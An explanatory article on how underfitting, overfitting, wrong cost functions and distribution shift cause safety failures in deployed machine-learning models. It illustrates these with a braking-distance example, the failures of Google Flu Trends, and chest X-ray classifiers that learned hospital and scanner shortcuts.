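# Underfitting, overfitting and wrong cost functions as causes of safety failures in deployed machine-learning models

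## How a model is fitted, and three ways the fit goes wrong

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such models to rank patients by risk, carmakers to recognise pedestrians, weather services to forecast storms, and software companies to answer questions and write code. The method is much the same everywhere. Engineers choose a flexible function with adjustable numbers called parameters, collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, and let a computer adjust the parameters until the function's outputs are close to those answers.

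This fitting can go wrong in three ways. A model *underfits* when it misses real structure in the data, because it is too simple or has learned too little about some of its inputs. It *overfits* when it learns accidents of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Training also makes some number, the cost function, as small as possible, and a model has a *wrong cost function* when the solution that minimizes this number is not what its users need. Each fault can stay hidden while the model's inputs resemble its training data and appear when conditions change, often after people have begun to rely on the model.

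### Training, testing and the common source

The recorded answer in each example is its label. A cost function, which much of the literature calls a loss function, turns the gap between prediction and label into a number. For quantities such as distances the usual choice is the squared error, (prediction − label)². Training looks for the parameters that make the average cost over all m examples as small as possible:

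average cost = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here h is the model, x an input, y its label and L the cost function. Algebra gives a formula for the lowest-cost parameters of a straight line, but no such formula exists for a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Instead, the computer starts from random parameters, works out which small change to each would lower the cost on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

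Fitting a model minimises its cost on the training examples, because that is the only cost the computer can calculate. The aim, however, is a low cost on new cases, since the answers for the training examples are already known. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) traces the difficulty of machine learning to the mismatch between these two goals.

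Engineers therefore divide their examples into three sets. They use the training data to fit the parameters, and the validation data to make choices that training leaves open, such as how large the model should be or when to stop. They set the test data aside until the end, then use them to estimate the model's final performance in what is called the held-out test. They can't use the validation data for this estimate, because if a team compares twenty models on them and keeps the best, part of that model's lead is luck with those particular examples.

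All of this assumes that the examples and the cases the model will handle in use are independent draws from one unchanging source ("independent and identically distributed"). Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. The average cost on a large test set is close to the average cost in use when the assumption holds, but when it fails, a good test score may be a poor guide to performance in use, however large the test set.

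### Underfitting and overfitting in one small example

A car that brakes steadily at 7 m/s² from a speed of v metres per second stops in d = v²/14 metres. Suppose an engineer who does not know this formula measures the stopping distance at 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, with errors of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 m. The engineer then fits two models by minimising the squared error, a straight line and a cubic (a curve with terms up to v³).

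| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Measured (m) | Straight line (m) | Cubic (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| 30 | 64.3 | none | 43.9 | 39.8 |

The line underfits because it cannot follow the bend in the true curve, though it misses the measurements by at most about 2.4 m, which might be acceptable for rough work. The cubic has four coefficients for four measurements, so it passes through every one of them and its training cost is zero. In doing so it also fits the half-metre measurement error, which is overfitting.

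At 30 m/s (108 km/h), both models dangerously underestimate the braking distance. A car that began to brake 43.9 m before an obstacle would still be moving at about 17 m/s when it reached it. The cubic does worse. Its prediction at 30 m/s is a weighted sum of the four measurements, with weights of −4, +15, −20 and +10. The 0.5 m measurement errors alternate in sign as the weights do, so their effects add up and the prediction is 0.5 × 49 = 24.5 m too short. This is the largest underestimate that errors of this size can produce. With every error's sign reversed, the same procedure would predict 88.8 m.

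Statisticians separate the two faults by imagining many repeats of the whole experiment, each with fresh measurement errors. The expected squared error at any one input then splits into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all the repeats. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from that average. Noise is the variance of the error in a new measurement, which no model can remove. The formula comes from writing the gap between a new measurement and a prediction as a sum of three differences: measurement minus truth, truth minus average prediction, and average prediction minus this prediction. Squaring the sum produces three squares and cross terms. The cross terms average to zero because the new error is independent of the fit and the predictions scatter around their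 own mean.

Underfitting shows up as bias and overfitting as variance. If each measurement error is independently +0.5 or −0.5 m with equal chance, the line has a squared bias of about 386 m² at 30 m/s and a variance of only 0.7 m². The cubic has no bias and a variance of about 185 m². Noise adds 0.25 m² to the expected squared error of both.

A third curve, d = kv², has only one parameter to fit, k, and its bias is zero and its variance 0.9. Fitted to the same four measurements, it predicts 63.8 m at 30 m/s, half a metre from the true value. It has fewer parameters than the line, and it has the right shape. A held-out test at ordinary speeds would hardly have distinguished it from the cubic, because between 5 and 20 m/s the cubic stays within 0.6 m of the true value and the kv² curve within 0.3 m. Telling the two apart requires a measurement at a higher speed.

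The textbook advice is to balance underfitting against overfitting when choosing the size of the family of candidate functions. Belkin and colleagues explain that if the family is too small, every function in it fits the training data poorly, and if it is too large, the best-fitting function may follow spurious patterns. In this account, error on new data forms a U-shaped curve as the family grows, and the engineer looks for the size with the lowest error. The account treats underfitting as a high average cost in training. Safety requires a broader definition, because a model can have a low average cost and still underfit a rare group of inputs that contributes little to the average.

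### The wrong cost function

Now give the engineer unlimited data and a model that can represent any curve, so that bias and variance both vanish. Suppose braking distance doubles on the 10% of days that are wet, and the model's only input is speed. At 20 m/s a dry stop takes 28.6 m and a wet one 57.1 m. Training on squared error looks for the prediction q that minimises

0.9 × (q − 28.6)² + 0.1 × (q − 57.1)²

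and the minimum lies at the mean, 31.4 m. No stop ever takes 31.4 m. The prediction is 2.9 m longer than necessary on dry days and 25.7 m too short on wet ones, when a car that relied on it would reach the obstacle at about 13 m/s. Meanwhile training has worked perfectly. It found the best solution, and the best solution is dangerous. (The same averaging smooths out the extremes in weather forecasts.) Switching to the absolute error does not help, since its minimum is the median, 28.6 m.

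The driver needs a distance that is nearly always enough. A cost function that targets the 95th percentile gives a penalty of 0.95 for each metre by which the prediction is too short and 0.05 for each metre by which it is too long. Anywhere between 28.6 and 57.1 m, adding a metre to the prediction reduces the average penalty for being too short by 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and increases the average penalty for being too long by 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so fitting raises the prediction to 57.1 m.

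The choice of percentile is a judgement about harm that can't be derived from the data. The 95th percentile would also stop working if only 4% of days were wet, because it would then be the dry distance again. Adding a sensor that detects whether the road is wet would also fix the problem, because minimising squared error would then give 28.6 m for dry roads and 57.1 m for wet ones. Whether a cost function is wrong therefore depends partly on the model's inputs.

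The label can be wrong as well as the formula. Often the quantity that matters is hard to record, so developers train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A model that fits the proxy perfectly may still be wrong about the quantity that matters. The same applies to models that learn from a reward signal, which is a cost function with its sign reversed.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs or outcomes in deployment differ from those in the training data. It has several forms, which call for different remedies.

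In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The drive at 30 m/s is an example, because the speed is outside the measured range but the law of braking has not changed. A model of the right form, such as the kv² curve, still predicts well under this shift.

In *label shift*, the frequency of each outcome changes, but its appearance does not. For example, a camera system that classifies roads as wet or dry might be trained where 10% of roads are wet and then sold where 40% are. If wet and dry roads are equally likely to produce a particular image, that image has a 10% chance of showing a wet road where the system was trained and a 40% chance where it was sold. A system that still assumes 10% of roads are wet will miss many wet roads.

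*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and output. If worn tyres cut the deceleration to 5 m/s², a stop from 20 m/s takes 40 m instead of 28.6 m. Even the kv² curve then fails, as would any model fitted to the old data with speed as its only input. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold in use. They usually fail through concept shift. Real changes tend to combine more than one form of shift.

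### Why very large networks can fit everything and still predict well

Modern neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well, so the braking cubic's failure doesn't justify distrusting every model with an exact fit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, in which the labels were replaced with random ones. Standard networks, with no change to their training settings, still fitted the training set perfectly. They were wrong on 90% of new images, the same rate as guessing, because the random labels gave them nothing to learn. Yet such networks predict new images well when they train on the true labels. It isn't obvious why their capacity to memorise does so little damage.

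Belkin and colleagues reconciled this with the U-shaped curve. They trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept adding parameters. Error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 parameters, where the model was just large enough to fit every example and had no predictive ability. With still more parameters the error fell again, below the bottom of the original U. This pattern is called *double descent*. The braking cubic, with four coefficients for four measurements, is at the peak, where only one cubic fits the measurements exactly and it has to fit their errors too. Beyond the peak many functions fit exactly. The training procedure in this experiment picked the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth, and a larger family contains smoother functions to pick from.

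The decomposition of error still holds under double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the variance rises sharply near the peak and can fall again beyond it, but warns that larger models do not always predict better. The mathematics of the peak is complete for linear regression and similar cases, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports that a full theory for deep networks is still missing.

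There is also a dispute about how much mystery remains. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions is enough, and reproduces the effect with a polynomial of degree 150 whose higher terms carry heavier penalties. He points to a guarantee that is decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true average cost ≤ training cost + Δ × √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

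where n is the number of examples, Δ the range of the cost, and P(h) the weight that function h received before anyone saw the data. The size of the family does not appear, only the weight of the function chosen. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this type. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction, and whether a function counts as simple depends on the language in which one describes it. The two positions are closer than they sound. The guarantee holds for any weighting fixed in advance, but it is useful only if the weighting happened to favour functions that suit the problem, and that is a substantive bet about the world.

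Double descent also does not apply to every large model. Belkin and colleagues estimate that an exact fit to ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters. Many networks for that dataset had fewer. Wilson notes that many large language models also have too few parameters, relative to their data, to count as overparametrised.

Neither side disputes the most important point for safety, which is that the guarantees and experiments concern new cases from the same source as the training data. Outside that source, a smooth exact fit can go wrong immediately. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. All three fitted the curve almost exactly in that range and diverged from it just outside. A network with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged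 and turn negative ones into zero, continues along a straight line of roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. If such a network had learned the braking curve perfectly up to 20 m/s, a straight continuation would give about 57 m at 30 m/s. This is more accurate than the prediction from either the line or the cubic, but the car would still hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, had earlier proved this straightening for two-layer ReLU networks in an idealised limit of infinite width. In experiments with ordinary networks, they saw it begin almost immediately outside the training range. They also found that, for extrapolation to work, the true relation must itself be linear and the training data must cover all directions. Rocha and colleagues cite work on image and text models whose predictions for unfamiliar inputs instead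 drift towards a constant, roughly the best single guess for the training data. They consider this in some respects more dangerous, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

Fitting the training data exactly can itself make a model fail in a new environment. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier trained on data from two environments, such as two hospitals. One feature relates to the label in the same way everywhere, while another relates to it differently in each environment. The paper proves that in some settings with far more dimensions than examples, any classifier that fits all the training data with some margin will almost certainly rely on the unstable feature so heavily that it does no better than chance in some possible environment. A method that does not require an exact fit succeeds in the same settings.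 The theorem covers a deliberately simple model, but *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) shows that exact fits stay harmless under covariate shift as long as the minor directions of variation in the inputs do not grow much larger in use than they were in training. Nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a future shift will meet that condition.

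### Why low average cost is not the whole of safety

Suppose one stop in a thousand happens at 30 m/s and the rest between 5 and 20 m/s. The cubic is wrong by 24.5 m at 30 m/s, where accuracy matters most. Its squared error there is about 600 m², but this adds only 0.6 m² to the average over all stops. The average stays below 1 m², which is an excellent score.

Varshney (2016) generalises this concern in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. He borrows a definition from safety engineering, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty here means that the probabilities are unknown because we lack knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. An event counts as harmful only if its human cost passes some threshold. Minimising average cost addresses risk, but Varshney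 identifies four things it leaves out.

The cases a model handles in deployment may come from a different source than its training examples, and that source may be unknown. Even when the source is the same, the training examples may leave out large regions where cases are rare. Predictions there depend entirely on the model's built-in tendencies, as the braking models' predictions at 30 m/s do. Averages also describe the long run, whereas a model in a clinic may be used on only a handful of patients, whose outcomes can be far worse than the expected ones. Finally, the usual cost function measures the distance between prediction and label and ignores how an error affects people. A prediction that is three metres too short can be fatal and one that is three metres too long a nuisance, yet squared error penalises both equally.

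Varshney concludes that minimizing average cost is enough for trivial decisions made billions of times, such as choosing the top story on a news page, but not for small numbers of consequential decisions, such as diagnoses or criminal sentences. A chatbot seems to fit neither type neatly, because it can answer an enormous number of questions and some of the people who ask will get medical advice. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) adds that machines acting in the physical world face far too many possible outcomes to list, let alone to cover with training examples.

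One objection is that probabilities can express all uncertainty, a view that Varshney acknowledges some decision theorists hold. On that view, safety could still be achieved by minimising average cost, given a better cost function and a wider range of imagined conditions. This may be right in theory, but in practice the probabilities for the unseen conditions would have to come from somewhere other than the training data, so the gap Varshney describes would remain.

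Varshney's remedies come from older branches of engineering. One is a safety margin, like the one in a bridge, which means minimising the worst shortfall over a range of conditions that might occur instead of the average cost. Another is to let the model decline to answer and hand the case to a person. Classifiers usually do this when an input lies near the boundary between two answers, but Varshney warns that in regions without training data the boundary's position is a guess, so the model can be wrong even about an input far from it. For rare combinations of features he would always send the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that human review takes time, so a system that must act within milliseconds can only have something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the operation in a reasonable manner.

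## Google Flu Trends and the flu that came out of season

Google Flu Trends was a free online service that used Google searches to estimate how common flu was. Google launched it in November 2008 and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. The service was meant to provide estimates sooner than the official figures. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of their visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes them one to two weeks late, while search counts are ready within a day.

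The original model passed a fair held-out test and then missed the first wave of a pandemic. Google's revised model overestimated flu for two years. Overfitting explains much of the first failure, even though the model was extremely simple. The second failure also had other causes.

### Forty-five terms out of fifty million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, set out the original method. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and counted how often people entered each one, week by week, as a share of all searches in the same place. The final model was a single equation:

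logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the selected queries, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Fitting sets only the two coefficients, β₀ and β₁.

To select the queries, the team tried each of the 50 million on its own as Q in each of the nine regions for which the CDC reported figures, which took 450 million fits. Every region had 128 weeks of data between September 2003 and March 2007. The team fitted each query to 96 of those weeks, measured the correlation between the estimate and the official figure on the other 32, and repeated this four times with different weeks left out. (A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means no linear relation.) They ranked the queries by average score and added up the best ones until the fit on the left-out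 weeks stopped improving, at 45 queries. Then they fitted the two coefficients to all 128 × 9 = 1,152 data points.

The researchers excluded the most recent 42 weeks of data, up to May 2008, from every step of building the model. On those weeks, the model's average correlation with the CDC figures was 0.97, compared with 0.90 on the training data. The lowest correlation for any region in those weeks was 0.92.

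Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, give the same totals of 50 million search terms and 1,152 data points, and trace the problem to the ratio between them. They write that the odds of finding terms that matched past flu but had no real connection to it were "quite high".

### How a two-coefficient model can overfit

The equation has as many coefficients as the straight line in the braking example, but it has more room to overfit because the team also used the same data to choose what to put into it. Picking the best of 50 million candidates is a form of fitting, and the more candidates there are, the more of the winner's score is due to luck.

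The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that N search terms have nothing to do with flu, and that the data consist of n independent points with normally distributed values. The chance that any one term has a correlation stronger than r, positive or negative, is then at most

(1 − r²)^((n − 2)/2)

Multiplying by N gives a ceiling on the number of unrelated terms that do this well. The best of them should score roughly the r at which that number falls to one:

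r = √(1 − N^(−2/(n − 2)))

With N = 50 million and n = 1,152, r is 0.17. Luck on that scale could never have produced the scores that Ginsberg and colleagues found. With n = 20, however, r is 0.93. (The exact distribution gives slightly lower values, 0.16 and 0.91.)

The flu data had 1,152 rows but far fewer independent points. Flu levels in one week are close to those of the week before, and the nine regions have epidemics at roughly the same time of year. The training data covered four winters. If each winter contributes about five separate facts, such as when the epidemic began, when it peaked and how high it rose, the whole dataset holds about 20. That figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a training correlation of 0.90 was weak evidence on its own. Ginsberg and colleagues argued that a random query would rarely fit all nine regions at once. This is true to the extent that the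 regions differ, but a query that simply rose every winter could fit them all.

Testing on a held-out winter was a good way to catch search terms that had matched four winters by chance, since they would probably fail in the fifth. It protected much less against terms that follow the season. Searches for high school basketball rise every winter, so they would have matched the held-out winter too. Such a term is a shortcut, because it predicts flu only when flu arrives in its usual months.

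None of the top 45 queries in the ranking was obviously unrelated to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were, including some about high school basketball. "Oscar nominations" ranked 81st. Lazer and colleagues write that the developers removed seasonal terms like these by hand, and call this a warning the developers should have heeded. The 2009 paper instead describes an automatic cut-off that happened to fall above the basketball queries. The warning holds either way, because a score that ranks basketball just behind flu remedies cannot be used to separate searches related to flu from searches that are only more common in winter.

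The 45 selected queries had a subtler version of the same weakness, because the model was mostly counting searches about illnesses that tend to accompany flu in winter. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written by Google and CDC staff, breaks down the queries' search volume by topic. Complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42%, related diseases such as strep throat 16%, and antibiotics and cold remedies 12% each. Queries containing the word "flu" made up 2%.

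### The missed wave of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza, widely known as swine flu, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried healthy people might push their estimates too high during a pandemic, but the estimates were far too low.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the shortfall by adding up how far the percentage of visits for flu-like illness exceeded the seasonal norm in each week of the wave. The official national total was 10.3 and the model's was 0.3. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while the model's estimate for the state never rose above 1.4%.

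Correlation concealed the error in the national estimates. Olson and colleagues found that the estimates had an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91 with the official figures during this same wave, because they rose and fell at the right times, though by a tiny fraction of the right amount. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave, but their window started about four weeks earlier and left out two weeks of intense news coverage. Over such a short period, a few weeks can change a correlation greatly.

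The best evidence that the choice of search terms was at fault comes from Cook and colleagues, who rebuilt the model with one query at a time. Before the pandemic, "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all tracked the official figures closely. During the pandemic, "symptoms of flu" still did, but the other two fell well below them. A model built on direct flu terms could have tracked the outbreak, but the selection procedure had no basis for choosing them because the indirect terms worked equally well for the winters in its training data.

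Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. Cook and colleagues suggest that people with flu may search differently in summer than in winter. They also cite evidence that people went to the doctor more readily with mild symptoms in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figure without any change in the amount of flu. Both would be concept shift, which no choice among the 50 million terms could have ruled out in advance.

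### Two years of overestimates

Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new version used about 160 queries, 72% of which contained the word "flu", and its training data included the first months of the pandemic. It tracked the national rise and fall of the autumn wave well, but Olson and colleagues found that it underestimated the total by about a quarter.

The model then went from underestimating flu to overestimating it. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in mid-January 2013 the model put flu-like illness at 10.56% of doctor visits when the CDC reported 4.52%. Correlation again did not reveal the error, as Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 for the 2012–13 season.

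In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) attribute the error to heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which they argue led healthy people to search for flu. They had designed the system's filters for search spikes of three to seven days, but this surge lasted all season. They also acknowledge that they had not retrained the model since 2009, because it had seemed to be working.

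Lazer and colleagues doubt that media coverage was the main cause, because the overestimates began more than a year before that winter and the 2009 model had made no comparable errors during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu scare of 2009. The early start of the overestimates is the stronger evidence. The 2009 model's training data covered the bird flu scare and the first wave of swine flu, so its good estimates for those periods partly reflect its fit to that data.

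Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine best explain the model's errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches to users, which could lead someone who typed a general flu query to search for treatments. In February 2012 it began to list possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. The researchers found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the queries in the model, so outsiders could not check them individually.

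Google's own account reports that, for the week in which the live model estimated 10.56%, the same method retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 estimated 8.21%. Elastic Net, which assigns each query its own weight and shrinks the weights towards zero, estimated 5.82%. Changes in search behaviour thus account for only part of the error, since a different model, still based on search data, could avoid most of it. However, the engineers tried these alternatives after they knew the right answer, so the comparison favours the alternatives. The 2009 revision may also have made the model more sensitive to news, since people who have just read about flu are likely to type the word "flu".

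### What simpler and later models achieved

Google Flu Trends was less accurate than a very simple rule, which predicts that this week's flu level will equal last week's official figure. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared the two on data from March 2007 to August 2015 and found that the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's model by 0.38. The rule has no parameters to fit, and it adjusted to the 2009 outbreak within a week.

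Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, consider this kind of comparison unfair. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first, incomplete release. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with first releases where they were available, and the gap narrowed to 0.27 against 0.42. Kandula and Shaman also note that Google offered the service as a supplement to official surveillance. When they corrected its estimates with recent official figures, the mean squared error fell by 44%, and by 89% in the 2012–13 season. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to a model of past official figures reduced its error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the training period. The searches therefore contained information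 about flu that the original design used poorly.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the 2013 version of the model, which used Elastic Net and reduced the effect of news coverage, overestimated flu in 23 of its first 31 weeks and put the peak about 30% too high. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement from the final version of 2014.

Outside researchers did better by refitting every week. Santillana and colleagues (2014) reselected the queries and updated the model each time the CDC published new figures. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, added the official figures themselves as inputs. Their model, ARGO, trains on the latest two years only and carries a penalty that removes most search terms, leaving about 14 of 100 in a typical week. They compared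 root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error), setting the error of the "same as last week" rule to 1:

| Method | H1N1 outbreak, 2009 | 2011–12 season | 2012–13 season | March 2009 to July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.77 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 2.22 |
| Last three official figures | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Google Flu Trends plus last three official figures | 0.58 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
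| Santillana and colleagues | 0.83 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| ARGO | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The Google Flu Trends figure for 2009 probably overstates the model's accuracy, because it may come from the revised version, which had trained on that outbreak. ARGO's figure is more informative because Yang and colleagues used search terms identified from data up to 28 March 2009, before the outbreak. ARGO still underestimated the first week, when past figures pulled its estimate towards the seasonal norm, then corrected itself by giving more weight to the searches. Frequent refitting limits how long an error lasts but cannot prevent the first one. Yang and colleagues also warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would still reduce accuracy until the model adjusted.

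Recent work on COVID-19 supports using searches as one signal among several. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) tested 12 data sources on 488 upswings of the disease in 152 US hospital regions. At a false alarm rate of 5%, official case and hospital data each caught 80% to 95% of the upswings. Three series of Google symptom searches were among the nine weaker sources, most of which caught half or fewer. Combining weak sources improved detection considerably. The researchers also searched all 4,095 possible combinations for the best one, and noted that this overfitted the choice to their data. Using all 12 sources instead lost at most 5% of the detection power.

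### Holding out whole seasons

A held-out test on a time series should leave out whole blocks of time. If the held-out weeks are scattered among the training weeks, the model has been trained on weeks close to each of them, and it may score well only because flu levels change slowly. The developers must also repeat every step, including the screening of search terms, without the held-out block. Otherwise they will have chosen the terms using data from the weeks the model is supposed to predict.

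Google held out a whole season for testing. Cook and colleagues note that the model did about as well on that season as on the training seasons, which they took as a sign that the model was not overfitting. But the held-out winter was ordinary, peaking in mid-February. The unusual winter, 2003–04, was in the training data. By Olson and colleagues' dating, flu took off around the start of November that year, at least five weeks earlier than in any of the next four winters, and peaked at the end of December. Holding out that winter would have tested whether the selected search terms tracked flu itself or only the time of year. The model's average error was larger in 2003–04 than in any other season before the pandemic, even though it had trained on that season, which was an early hint that the terms tracked the time of year.

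An outbreak outside winter would have been a more direct test, but none was available in 2008. The CDC supplied no figures for the summer months, so Ginsberg and colleagues left those weeks out of the fitting and described their summer estimates as unvalidated. New York City's emergency departments did record flu-like illness all year. Comparing the model's estimates with those records could have shown whether they stayed low in a quiet summer, but not whether they would rise in a summer outbreak.

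The data for that test existed by September 2009, but Google used them to train the new model. Its correlation of 0.95 with the first pandemic wave therefore showed only that it could fit an outbreak in its training data. The engineers could first have built the model without data from March to September 2009 and then checked whether it detected the wave.

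## Image classifiers that failed at a new hospital and a new camera angle

Like the winter search terms, an image classifier can pass a held-out test by relying on an accidental pattern in its data. When a team randomly splits one collection of images into a training set and a test set, any accidental pattern created by how the images were collected appears in both. A model that uses the pattern as a shortcut scores well on the test set, and its accuracy drops only on images from elsewhere. Exposing the shortcut requires external validation, which means testing the model on data from a place, time or instrument not used in development.

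Chest X-ray models are the best-documented examples. Much less is documented about an experimental target recogniser that a US Air Force general described in 2021, but that case also shows a model whose stated confidence stayed high while most of its answers were wrong.

### Pneumonia models that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested the networks on held-out images from the same two systems and on 3,807 images from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The model trained on both systems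 reached 0.931 on the held-out images and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Even the first figure overstated how well the model worked within either hospital. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The first figure was higher because it also included comparisons between the hospitals, and 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, scores 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and the NIH about 80% of the others. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so this method ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and the tie counts as half, which brings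 the total to about 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check that the pneumonia models exploited this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. All five had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

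| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, held-out test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger difference between the hospitals raised the held-out score and lowered the score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia. The experiment is still strong evidence, because the researchers changed only the suspected cause and the gap disappeared when they removed it.

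Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could also use the make of the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

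Zech and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting in the usual statistical sense, since every score came from held-out images. In the broader sense of learning accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere, the models did overfit, though to the hospitals and not to individual images. More images from the same hospitals would help a model that had memorised individual patients, but they would leave the hospital shortcut as useful as before.

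### COVID-19 detectors and the marks on the X-ray

In 2020 researchers published hundreds of papers on models that detect COVID-19 in chest images, many reporting near-perfect accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these researchers had taken their positive images from one source and their negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly, even if it is unrelated to the disease.

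They rebuilt a typical model to see what it had learned. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset in which both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. They expected it to contain fewer shortcuts.

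DeGrave and colleagues found that the model trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Valencia images. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The model trained on the Valencia images generalized no better, with an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out Valencia images and 0.70 on images from outside that dataset.

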